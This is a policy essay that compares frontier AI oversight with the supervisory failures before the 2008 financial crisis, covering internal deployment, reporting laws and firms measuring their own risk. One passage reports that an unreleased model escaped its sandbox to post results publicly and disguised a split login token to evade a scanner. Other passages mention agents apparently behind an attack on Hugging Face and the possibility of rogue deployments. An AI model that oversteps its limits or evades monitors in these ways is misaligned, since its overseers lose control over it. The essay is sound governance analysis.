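# Whether frontier AI governance is likely to fail on the scale of 2008, and what evidence would settle it

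## What failed in 2008 and what would count as a comparable AI failure

The financial crisis of 2007–2009 was the most severe banking crisis in the United States since the 1930s. It began with losses on American home loans and grew into a worldwide recession. The official inquiry put much of the blame on supervisors who had missed risks or failed to act on them. Several researchers now argue that many of the same faults exist in how governments oversee frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the systems built on them). Judging that argument requires knowing what went wrong in 2008 and how large an AI failure would have to be to be comparable.

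### How the crisis unfolded

A bank that keeps the mortgages it makes bears the risk of default for up to thirty years, so it has a reason to lend only to people who can pay. Securitisation weakened that incentive. Lenders sold their mortgages to investment banks, which pooled thousands of them and sold investors claims on the combined payments, so the original lender soon had its money back and somebody else held the risk. Rating agencies, private companies that grade the safety of debt, rated many of these securities very safe using models with faulty assumptions. Banks then packaged the securities into further securities. *Financial Regulatory Reform* (2013), a study by the US Government Accountability Office, lists as one contributing factor to the crisis that securitisation made it hard to tell how large the exposures were and who had them.

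The firms holding the securities had bought them largely with borrowed money. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, the five big investment banks had by one measure as much as $40 of assets for every $1 of capital. At that ratio, a 2.5% fall in the value of the assets wipes out the firm's capital. The banks also had to renew much of their borrowing every day, using the mortgage securities themselves as collateral. A nervous lender could refuse to renew a loan without having to prove that the bank was insolvent.

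House prices peaked in April 2006 and fell nearly 29% by June 2009. Two hedge funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in the summer of 2007, and in August banks became wary of lending to one another. In March 2008 Bear Stearns itself collapsed. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes a one-week run by its lenders, hedge fund customers and trading partners that ended in a government-backed takeover. In September the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which backed a large part of American mortgage lending. Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, then filed for bankruptcy, and the government rescued AIG, an insurer heavily exposed to mortgage securities.

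Lehman's failure did most of its damage outside Lehman. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, described one way the damage spread in testimony to the Commission, reproduced by Crane Data, a publisher of money-fund news. A money market fund called the Reserve Primary Fund held Lehman's short-term debt and took a loss on it. Investors had treated such funds as being as good as cash, and they now pulled their money out of other funds too. Those funds were big buyers of commercial paper, the short-term debt large companies use to cover their daily bills, so the cost of that borrowing rose sharply, and the car maker General Motors ran into trouble as a result. The Federal Reserve lent heavily to the surviving firms, and in October Congress authorised $700 billion for a rescue.

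### What it cost

American output, the value of all goods and services produced, fell by nearly 5% between December 2007 and June 2009 and did not return to its earlier level until the third quarter of 2011. That drop understates the damage, since the economy would have grown in those years without a crisis. Economists therefore estimate what output would have been without the crisis and add up each year's shortfall. GAO collected several such estimates for the United States. Americans for Financial Reform (2015), an advocacy coalition, cites a worldwide estimate from Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England.

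| Estimate | Cumulative lost output | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office, January 2012 | $5.7 trillion, US | Output is back at its potential by 2018 |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists, June 2012 | 31% of a year's trend output, US (about $4 trillion) | Only the first four years count |
| Studies of earlier crises, applied to this one by GAO | Over $13 trillion, US | Much of the loss is permanent |
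| Haldane | $60–200 trillion, world | Some of the loss is permanent |

The American figures differ by a factor of three, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about whether the economy ever returns to its old path. Losses stop accumulating if it does, but if it only regains its old growth rate from a lower level, there is a shortfall every year and the total keeps rising. No later data will fully settle this, because nobody can observe the path the economy would have taken without the crisis. GAO put the loss at between a few trillion dollars and over $10 trillion, and warned that researchers cannot cleanly separate the cost of the crisis from the effects of other factors, including government policy.

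Unemployment reached about 10% in October 2009 and stayed above 8% for more than three years. When the Commission published its findings in January 2011, more than 26 million Americans were out of work, unable to find full-time work or no longer looking. About four million families had lost their homes, and households had lost some $11 trillion in wealth. GW Today's *A Fiscal Failure* (2011), a report from the launch, highlighted the lost homes and wealth. The median family's net worth fell by $49,100, or nearly 39%, between 2007 and 2010. However, economists told GAO that prices before the crisis were probably a bubble, in which case part of the "lost" wealth had never existed.

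### Watching each firm and watching the whole

Regulators use microprudential oversight to check whether each firm is safe on its own, and macroprudential oversight to check whether the whole sector is safe, including from risks that firms share. The two checks can give different results. If ten banks hold the same bond and its price dips, each bank can protect itself by selling, and an examiner looking at any one of them would approve. But if all ten sell at once, the price collapses and all ten end up weaker.

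Before 2008 the United States had plenty of oversight of individual financial firms but little of the financial system as a whole. Different agencies supervised banks, thrifts, brokers and futures traders. Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council to look for threats to the whole system only after the crisis. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that officials thought risk had been diversified when it had been concentrated, and that regulators kept rating institutions safe and sound until shortly before some of them collapsed.

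In AI, the firms in question are the developers of frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Most of the large developers have published a safety framework, a policy that names dangerous capability levels and the safeguards each requires. For example, a developer might commit to stronger security once a model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) classifies these frameworks and most proposals for regulation as microprudential, because each concerns the safety of one model or one decision to release it.

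Outside oversight of developers is weak in the United States and somewhat stronger in Europe. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and states are legislating in its absence (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). A presidential order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which the government examines frontier models before release. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but did not release it to the public (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). On September 29 six technology companies signed a one-page White House accord, also voluntary, that promises internal controls and outside audits (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). The federal testing centre, CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its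 British counterpart's budget; it has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research (Associated Press, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, Independent en Español). The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, test them adversarially and report serious incidents.

### The claim that frontier AI repeats the pattern

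The broadest version of the comparison comes from Paech and Cohen (2026), in *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They identify six challenges that defeated or strained financial regulators and that they expect to recur in digital markets:

- firms know more than their supervisors;
- supervisors struggle to recognise risk to the system as a whole;
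- rules adapt too slowly;
- late intervention lets bad practices settle in, so that the timing of a rule shapes what it can later change;
- regulation on paper may have little effect in practice;
- national authorities fail to co-ordinate.

The evidence is eighteen case studies, according to *Governing the digital economy demands a post-financial crisis scale of commitment* (2026), a notice from LSE, where Paech teaches. They run from the 2008 crisis to the later rise of digital finance.

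In *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, Paech argues that regulators have to set up reporting duties in advance, because they cannot act on a risk they cannot see. He wants them to have the authority to act on a forecast of harm, without waiting for the equivalent of a bank run, and to treat activities with the same risks alike, whatever their legal form. He also points out that officials improvised their responses to Bear Stearns and Lehman, but could follow procedures prepared beforehand when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. The paper concludes that governing the digital economy will need resources on the scale of the post-2008 reforms.

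Paech thinks digital regulation is harder than financial supervision in one respect, because governments disagree about what they want from it. Financial supervisors could agree that they wanted stability, whereas the aims of digital regulation, such as privacy, competition, free expression and innovation, conflict. That seems right, though the objection is weaker for frontier AI than for social media, since few governments want models that help to crash a power grid. The paper covers the whole digital economy, of which AI is only one part, so its parallels do not necessarily apply to a handful of AI developers. Case studies of a disaster are also limited as evidence, because they can show how poor visibility contributed to the crash of 2008 but not how often supervisors with equally poor visibility have avoided a crash by luck.

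In a paper for a July 2026 machine learning conference, Mehta argues that frontier AI governance faces a problem "structurally analogous" to that of banking regulation before 2008. Mehta bases the analogy on two gaps. First, discovering a risk does not guarantee that anyone acts on it. Second, reviewing models one at a time cannot reveal related risks building up across the sector. Mehta illustrates the second gap with a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. An attacker finds one that works against one developer's system, and it also works against similar systems at other developers before any one company's review has caught up.

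Mehta proposes measurements modelled on bank capital rules but acknowledges four limits to the analogy. Auditors cannot check capability as they would an entry on a balance sheet. No market continuously reprices a developer's risk the way lenders repriced Bear Stearns's. AI capabilities change over weeks or quarters, while credit booms develop over years. A central bank can supply money to a panicking market, but no authority has an equivalent tool for a misaligned system that has already spread. The first two limits suggest that bank-style supervision might not prevent a failure, and the last two suggest that a failure might be worse than in finance. The paper is a design proposal without experiments, so it offers more a hypothesis about the sector than evidence for one.

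Both papers describe blind spots, which are lasting features of an oversight system that keep supervisors from seeing a risk or acting on it. Five blind spots from 2008 might have counterparts in AI.

1. **Unseen activity.** Shadow banks did the work of banks outside the regulatory perimeter, the line between the firms and activities that a rule covers and those it does not. The AI candidate is internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before release or without any release.
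2. **Self-measurement.** Supervisors relied on banks' own models of their risk. Developers run many of the evaluations, or tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, that decide which safeguards they apply.
3. **Paid checkers.** Rating agencies earned their fees from the firms whose securities they graded, and AI developers now choose and pay some of their outside evaluators.
4. **Common exposure.** Firms that looked separate held the same mortgage risk, so one event could hit them together. Developers and their customers may share models, cloud providers and security flaws.
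5. **Unheeded warnings.** Officials had signs of trouble in the mortgage market years before the crash and did little about them. AI has had its own near misses, events that exposed a dangerous fault without causing large losses.

How fast authorities can detect and contain a failure matters as well, because speed decides how much damage any of the five can do.

### A test for "2008-scale"

A sector could have all of these faults and still fail only in small ways. "Another 2008" refers to the size of a failure as well as its structure, so it needs a definition clear enough to settle, after the event, whether one occurred. Three conditions seem to capture what defined the 2008 failure.

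To be comparable in size, an AI failure must cost at least $3 trillion, counting lost output and deaths together. That is the bottom of GAO's range and below every American estimate in the table, even before adjusting for inflation. It is also only about a tenth of what the United States now produces in a year. This low threshold makes it easier for an AI failure to count as comparable.

AI might kill people directly, which the banking crisis for the most part did not, so the test needs an exchange rate between deaths and money. US agencies already use one when they decide whether a safety rule justifies its cost. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, then together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation uses a figure slightly above that. With *Y* for lost output and *D* for deaths, the total loss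 is

*L* = *Y* + $13 million × *D*

and the failure is large enough if *L* reaches $3 trillion. With no economic loss at all, that takes about 230,000 deaths. A disaster that cost $1 trillion in output and killed 160,000 people would also just qualify. The method has an obvious weakness: agencies derive the $13 million from small risks spread thinly over many people, and few would accept that it prices a massacre correctly. At $10 million a death the bar rises to 300,000, which is a tolerable error for a test that only needs to get the order of magnitude right. Falls in share prices and house prices stay out of the sum, for the reason that economists gave GAO.

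The failure **spreads**, doing serious harm to firms or sectors beyond the one where it began. The harm can pass from one firm to another, as it did from Lehman to a money fund to General Motors, or it can hit many firms at once because they share an exposure, as with a jailbreak that works on every developer's models.

**Preventability.** A failure counts only if competent oversight could have prevented it or kept it below the size threshold. Without this condition, an enemy state's all-out attack might count as a governance failure. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Conclusions* called the 2008 crisis avoidable. Its chief example was the Federal Reserve, which had the power to set prudent standards for mortgage lending and did not use it. It also blamed regulators for not seeking powers they lacked. A fair version of the condition therefore asks whether the information existed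 or a supervisor could have demanded it, whether a supervisor had the power to act or could have sought it, and whether acting would have made enough difference. Reasonable people will still disagree, because this is a judgement about events that did not happen. Even on 2008, four of the Commission's ten members dissented, in two separate statements.

The bankruptcy of a single developer would probably not meet the test, even though its shareholders could lose hundreds of billions of dollars. The studies that GAO reviewed do not count the stock market crash of 1987 or the collapse of technology shares in 2000–2001 as banking crises, because neither strained the financial system enough to threaten the economy. But Lehman was also a single bankrupt firm, and it differed from a failed internet company in who had lent to it and who depended on those lenders. Whether a developer's bankruptcy met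 the test would therefore depend on its debts and its customers.

A cyberattack that did $1 billion of damage would be too small to count as a comparable failure, which requires a loss of $3 trillion, even though it might well spread across firms and better oversight might well have stopped it. It would still be evidence that defences are weak.

The third case is a cascade through critical services, in which attackers, or an AI system acting outside its developer's control, exploit a flaw in a model that payment networks, hospitals and electricity companies all rely on. The failure would spread across sectors because they share the model, but it would be harder for the losses to reach a comparable size. The American economy produces around $30 trillion a year, so halting a fifth of it for a month would cost about $500 billion, and the shutdown would have to last six months to cost $3 trillion.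 A shorter cascade could qualify if it killed large numbers of people or did lasting damage to the economy. Whether the failure was preventable would depend on whether any supervisor knew, or could have found out, how many services relied on the same model. Of the three cases, only this one resembles 2008 in kind, though most versions of it would be too small to qualify.

### The same words in the statute book

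American law uses "catastrophic risk" for much smaller events. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets the line at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, had 100 people and the same sum. Anthropic used California's figures in a draft federal bill that it showed to lawmakers, according to the Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. The test for a 2008-scale failure is 3,000 times higher in money and about 4,600 times higher in deaths. (The two halves of the statutory line agree fairly well with each other, as it happens: 50 deaths at $13 million each come to $650 million.)

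The laws have good reason to set low thresholds, because these determine when a company must take precautions or when an official may step in, and legislators want both to happen long before losses reach trillions. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill before the House, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work on a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk", as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains. Cato, a libertarian think tank, likes a numerical threshold because it leaves an administration less room to shut down a company it dislikes. But AI harm that is "catastrophic" in the legal sense could occur many times without another 2008, so a forecast of such harm shouldn't be read as a forecast of a failure on that scale.

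"Systemic risk" causes more confusion, because the European Union has borrowed the term from finance and changed its meaning. Bank supervisors use it for the danger that trouble in one institution will bring down others through the connections between them. The EU AI Act uses it for risks that are specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and that significantly affect the European market or involve harm to health, safety, rights or society that can spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

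The European definition covers the spread of harm, but it assigns systemic risk to one model at a time. A very capable model can therefore be legally classified as a systemic risk even if no other company depends on it. Twenty smaller models that share a security flaw could escape the category if each is below the computing threshold, even if half the banks in Europe used them. Mehta treats the Act's designation of models as the nearest existing precedent for applying to AI the stricter tier of rules that regulators impose on the world's most important banks. But supervising individual large models more closely is still microprudential work.

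## What supervisors could not see: shadow banks and unreleased models

Banks borrow money that depositors can withdraw at any moment and lend it out for years. This makes them prone to runs, so governments insure the deposits and in return require banks to hold capital and let examiners inspect their books. Before 2008, most of these duties applied only to licensed banks. Shadow banks also used short-term borrowing to make long-term loans, but they did so without a licence, so they ran the same risks and escaped most of the duties. By 2007 they were roughly as large as the supervised banking system.

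### How lending moved outside the banks

Banks moved much of their lending into companies they had set up. International rules required a bank to hold about $8 of capital against $100 of ordinary business loans. The bank could instead transfer the loans to a conduit, a shell company with almost no capital of its own. The conduit paid for the loans by selling commercial paper, short-term debt that it had to repay and reissue every few weeks. Investors bought the paper because the bank promised to fund the conduit if it ran out of buyers. From 2004, American rules required only about 80 cents of capital for each $100 promised, provided the promise ran for less than a year. The bank could therefore hold nine-tenths less capital against the loans while keeping most of the risk, since buyers were most likely to disappear when the loans looked bad.

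Sometimes the bank kept the risk even though it had not made the promise. Citigroup had no general legal duty to rescue its structured investment vehicles, which were similar to the conduit but riskier, but in December 2007 it took $49 billion of their assets back onto its own books.

A large share of the cash came from money market funds, which grew up in the 1970s, when the law capped the interest banks could pay on deposits but not what funds could pay. By 2007 they held about $3 trillion, without deposit insurance or any capital to absorb a loss. A saver's money could pass through a fund and a conduit into a mortgage, so the chain as a whole did what a bank does, though no single firm in it looked like a bank.

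Derivatives spread the risk further. In a credit default swap, the seller collects a regular fee and pays out if a particular bond defaults, much as an insurer would. Insurers have to keep reserves against claims, but Congress had largely exempted privately negotiated ("over-the-counter") derivatives from regulation in 2000. By June 2008, over-the-counter derivatives of all kinds had a face value of $673 trillion. Their market value, a better guide to what the parties owed one another, was about $20 trillion. Each party kept its own records, and no authority had a complete list of who owed what to whom. The insurer AIG had sold protection on tens of billions of dollars of mortgage securities. Because AIG owned a savings bank, its group supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision, an agency for savings banks.

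### Why the examiners missed it

Bank examiners treated a conduit as a short-term commitment with a small capital charge. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) treated money market funds as investment products and concentrated on what they held and disclosed. State regulators examined AIG's insurance companies but not the unit that sold the swaps. Each could do its job competently without noticing that the conduits, the funds and the swaps all depended on the same mortgages.

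In a speech in June 2008, three months after Bear Stearns collapsed, Timothy Geithner, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, described the size of the shadow banking sector. In early 2007, he said, conduits and similar vehicles had about $2.2 trillion of assets, and investors were financing another $2.5 trillion overnight in one large market for secured loans. Hedge funds held $1.8 trillion and the five big investment banks $4 trillion. The total is $10.5 trillion, compared with about $10 trillion for the whole banking system. This counts some assets twice, because the investment banks did much of their own borrowing overnight, but even half the total would be about half the size of the banking system.

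Little of this was secret. The Federal Reserve published figures on commercial paper every week. Supervisors lacked information about connections, such as which bank would have to rescue which vehicle, and for how much.

From 2004 the SEC supervised each of the five investment banking groups as a whole, under a programme they had joined voluntarily. Its chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme in September 2008 and said the crisis had shown that voluntary regulation does not work. He thought the firms' freedom to withdraw had weakened the SEC's authority over them.

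### What developers run inside the company

Internal deployment is the AI counterpart of shadow banking. Staff often work with versions of a model that the company never releases. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request because the developer has left out the training to refuse. Internal systems may also be able to change the company's code, call on other AI systems or start training runs.

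Internal models also tend to be more capable than public ones. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a chapter of a legal commentary, reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, that the best internal systems were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones in early 2026.

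Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on scale. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer) were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. The company screens every action before an agent carries it out. It counted more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 actions. Anthropic said its models never worked fully autonomously in the research it measured.

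OpenAI has mainly used mathematics to show what its unreleased models can do. In May 2026 it announced that one of them had disproved a long-standing conjecture in geometry, and it later published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In October it released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). Some of the manuscripts may contain errors, but OpenAI was using a model able to write them before outsiders could test it.

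The model behind the May result had also evaded its restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff told it to post some results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and posted them on a public website. In another task, a scanner blocked it from using a login token, so it split the token in two, disguised the halves and reassembled them where the scanner would not detect them. OpenAI paused internal use, built monitoring that checks whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. The public learned of the pause on July 20, several weeks after the model was back in use.

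All these facts come from the developers, who chose what to publish and when. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. A supervisor who relied on such announcements would know less about the companies that chose to publish less.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the one serious attempt so far at an outside assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made it hard to shut down. Any company could redact information about itself or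 withdraw without the public learning of it, so a reader cannot tell whether xAI, an obvious candidate, refused, left partway through or was never invited. Cox had complained that investment banks were also free to withdraw from supervision.

### Who must report what

Three laws now require some developers to tell a government about frontier models: the European Union's AI Act, California's transparency act (SB 53), and New York's RAISE Act. A Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet their duties under the EU act.

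| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | European Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Regular reports | Safety framework; a detailed report on each model placed on the market | Quarterly summary of risks from internal use | Quarterly summary of risks from internal use |
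| Deadline for serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Training compute that triggers the strictest duties | 10^25 operations | 10^26, plus a revenue test | 10^26, plus a revenue test |
| In force from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Only the European and Californian reporting duties apply throughout December 2026, because New York's start later (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). New York amended its law in March 2026 to bring it close to California's (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, *The new frontier*), but kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents. New York's law lacks California's protection for certain employees who report dangers. Unlike California's, it also exempts universities and covers only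 models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026).

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that never leaves the company. The Act applies to general-purpose models that a developer places "on the market", which suggests a release. But Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, and the Act's definition of putting into service includes a company's "own use". An internal coding agent combines a model with tools and server access, so Pistillo thinks the Act arguably covers it. Kwon and Casper agree that the Act would cover most internal models in operational use.

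The best argument on the other side comes from the same recital, which exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could claim that exemption for its research agents. A regulator could answer that agents writing the code for the next commercial model are essential to a product, which seems to me the better reading. Mehta, however, puts purely internal tools largely outside any formal regime.

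The answer matters because, under the Code, developers submit a detailed report only when they place a model on the market. If an internal model does not count as placed on the market, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive little beyond the company's safety framework, which describes its procedures in general terms. The Code also binds only the companies that sign it, and Meta declined to sign in 2025.

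Laws in California and New York explicitly address companies' internal use of their own models. A large developer's safety framework must address catastrophic risk from this use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also review its assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". The quarterly reports are summaries without the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper find that neither law provides a way to check them.

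A quarterly report can miss what happens between reporting dates. Kwon and Casper describe a hypothetical system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March the system may be far more capable, yet the company decides whether any of the changes was large enough to disclose. In finance, Lehman Brothers exploited this gap deliberately. It used a form of short-term borrowing to move about $50 billion of assets off its balance sheet at the end of each of its last reported quarters, and took them back days later.

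It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incidents it described in July. In California, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls is a critical safety incident only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A disguised login token might not meet the second condition. The state keeps the reports confidential and will publish its first anonymised summary in 2027, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed a report. If OpenAI broke the rule, the penalty could not exceed $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

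Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so that anyone can run or alter the model. The European Act waives some paperwork for free and open-source models, though not for those it classifies as a systemic risk. The American laws have no such exemption, but according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, they impose duties only on developers. A bank that downloads a model and runs thousands of copies inside its own systems does not have to report to either state under these laws.

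### Regulating the model or the company

The compute thresholds exclude any model trained with less compute. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the thresholds are therefore a poor guide to danger. Their main example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations but could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Models of this type also do better when given more computing time to work on an answer, which a threshold based on training compute does not measure.

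Even counting the operations is awkward. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a training run that failed halfway, and lawmakers have to decide whether that computing counts. The hardest case is a model above the threshold that discovers a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train an equally capable successor below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the rules should cover the successor. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions can be answered, but that companies would have an incentive to exploit the details and stay just under the threshold.

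One proposal would instead apply the rules to companies above a certain size, measured for example by annual spending on AI research or computing. A company's duties would then cover everything it does, including models it never releases and risks with little connection to any one model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems. This would deal with most of the internal deployment problem, since nobody would have to decide whether a model had been "deployed".

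Finance is a mixed precedent for regulating AI developers as entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that American law often regulates financial firms this way. But shadow banking grew because the rules applied to licensed banks, and other entities could do the same work. Paech responds to this problem by demanding that regulators treat the same risks alike, whatever the legal form. A test based on spending would be harder to escape than one based on licences, because frontier models cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to develop, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms developing them. It would still miss a low-spending laboratory that copied a high-spending one's methods, and a bank running an open-weight model.

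California's strictest duties, including the quarterly summaries, apply only to developers that have both a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million. Covering developers that meet either condition would be more sensible for internal deployment, because a company that keeps its models to itself has nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded in 2024, began with a plan to release no product until it had built superintelligence. Such a company could stay below the revenue threshold however powerful its model was, and would then owe California no regular report on how it used the model.

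### Have developers moved models out of sight?

There is good evidence that banks moved their lending partly to avoid the capital rules. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, in *Securitization without Risk Transfer* (2013), found that banks designed their guarantees to conduits in ways that reduced the capital they had to hold. In Spain and Portugal, regulators required the same capital whether a loan sat in a conduit or on the bank's own books, and banks there sponsored few conduits, if any.

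I know of no case in which a developer has kept a model internal to avoid a rule. OpenAI attributes its pause to unsafe behaviour, and developers also hold models back to finish testing them or because they are too expensive to serve to the public. In the closest case, Meta told Axios in 2024 that it would withhold a new model from the European Union because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable. Meta planned to release the model elsewhere, so it would not have been hidden, but this shows that a developer will change its release plans in response to regulation.

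The lack of a known case is only modest evidence that none exists, because Kwon and Casper expect that outsiders would learn of an undeclared internal system only if an employee spoke up or the company eventually released it. But a victim may notice a failure that reaches the outside world, though not the months of ordinary use before it. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

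Developers' incentives are a better reason to doubt that they are hiding models. A bank that moved a loan into a conduit kept most of the profit and cut the capital it had to hold against the loan by nine-tenths. A developer that withholds a model loses the revenue from selling it and currently avoids only some paperwork and the risk of a modest fine. The present gap therefore seems to be in what the rules cover, because legislators wrote them for products and developers found valuable uses for models before releasing them as products.

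That could change if releasing a model became harder while using it internally stayed easy. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, would forbid developers to deploy an advanced model without taking part in a government evaluation programme, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that the ban could not apply to a model used only inside the company. They add that officials cannot demand records from a developer they do not know about, although with so few companies at the frontier, it is harder to know which models to ask about. Under such a law, a developer that gained enough from using its models to speed up its own research would have a reason to keep the best ones internal.

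## Firms that measure their own risk

A supervisor who can see an activity still has to judge how dangerous it is, and the firm running it usually has the best data. This is why regulators before 2008 let large banks calculate much of their own capital requirement. Frontier AI developers have more freedom than those banks had, because they also decide what counts as dangerous and what to do about it.

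### Value-at-risk

Banks measured their trading risk using value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. A typical bank took each day's price changes from the past year or more, calculated how they would affect its current holdings, and ranked the results. If the holdings would have lost more than $20 million on 1% of those days, their one-day value-at-risk at the 99% level was $20 million. From the late 1990s, regulators let banks with approved models set their trading capital at a multiple of their value-at-risk.

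Value-at-risk at the 99% level is the loss at which the worst 1% of outcomes begins. It doesn't measure how bad those outcomes get. If a position has a 0.5% chance of losing $100 million and no other possible loss, its value-at-risk is zero, because it loses nothing in 99.5% of cases, but its expected loss is $500,000. The value-at-risk would still be zero if the possible loss were $10 billion. A trader working under a value-at-risk limit could therefore collect fees for insuring others against rare disasters and appear to be taking no risk.

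Splitting risk across desks can also hide it. If three desks each held one of three independent positions of this kind, they would all report a value-at-risk of zero. A single portfolio holding all three has a value-at-risk of $100 million, because the chance of at least one loss is about 1.5%.

The result also depends on which period the data comes from. In 2006, recent price histories contained no steep nationwide fall in American house prices. In August 2007, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs said the bank was seeing market moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If market moves followed a bell curve, nobody would expect even one that large in the lifetime of the universe, so the models were probably wrong.

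### What banks did when their own estimates set their capital

Basel II, an international agreement that Germany introduced in 2007, extended internal models from trading to ordinary loans. Under the older rules, an unsecured loan to a company required the same capital whether the company was thriving or nearly bankrupt. Basel II let a bank estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and a fixed formula turned the estimate into a capital requirement. This had a good rationale, since a bank with safe borrowers no longer had to hold as much capital as one with risky borrowers. But a bank could now also save capital by estimating low. (American commercial banks were slower to adopt Basel II, but the five big investment banks used similar models under the SEC's voluntary programme.)

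*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) measured what banks did with this freedom, using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks sampled, 45 large ones chose the model-based approach, and these made about half the loans. Supervisors examined each model before a bank could use it to calculate its capital requirement, so banks moved their loans to the new approach one portfolio at a time over several years. During the transition, a company might have loans from two of these banks, one in a portfolio that had already moved and one in a portfolio still waiting for approval. Both banks had to estimate the chance that the company would default, but a low estimate reduced the capital requirement only for the bank whose portfolio had moved.

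Banks' estimates of the same company's default risk in the same year were 22–29% lower when they were used to set capital requirements than when they were not. At the median level of risk, that reduced the capital requirement by 12.5–17.5%. Behn and colleagues calculated that, across all the model-based loans, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital if the formula had used actual default rates. The banks charged at least as much interest on these loans as on the others, which suggests that they knew the loans were no safer. Banks that were short of capital understated the risk more.

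None of this required anyone to falsify a number. When an existing loan moved to the new approach, its estimate did not change significantly. But for loans made in the year after the reform, estimates fell short of 2010 defaults by about one percentage point more than for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people have a reason to aim at it. Supervisory approval did not prevent the understatement, even though a bank had to have used each model internally for at least three years. The understatement was smaller for the few companies that also had an outside agency's rating, possibly because a supervisor could compare the bank's estimate with that rating.

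The study covers loans up to 2012, so it shows how self-measurement distorts estimates but not how much the distortion contributed to the crash. Trading models seem to have had a similar problem. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) found that US banks under-reported risk 50% more after regulators changed the rules to capture market risk better.

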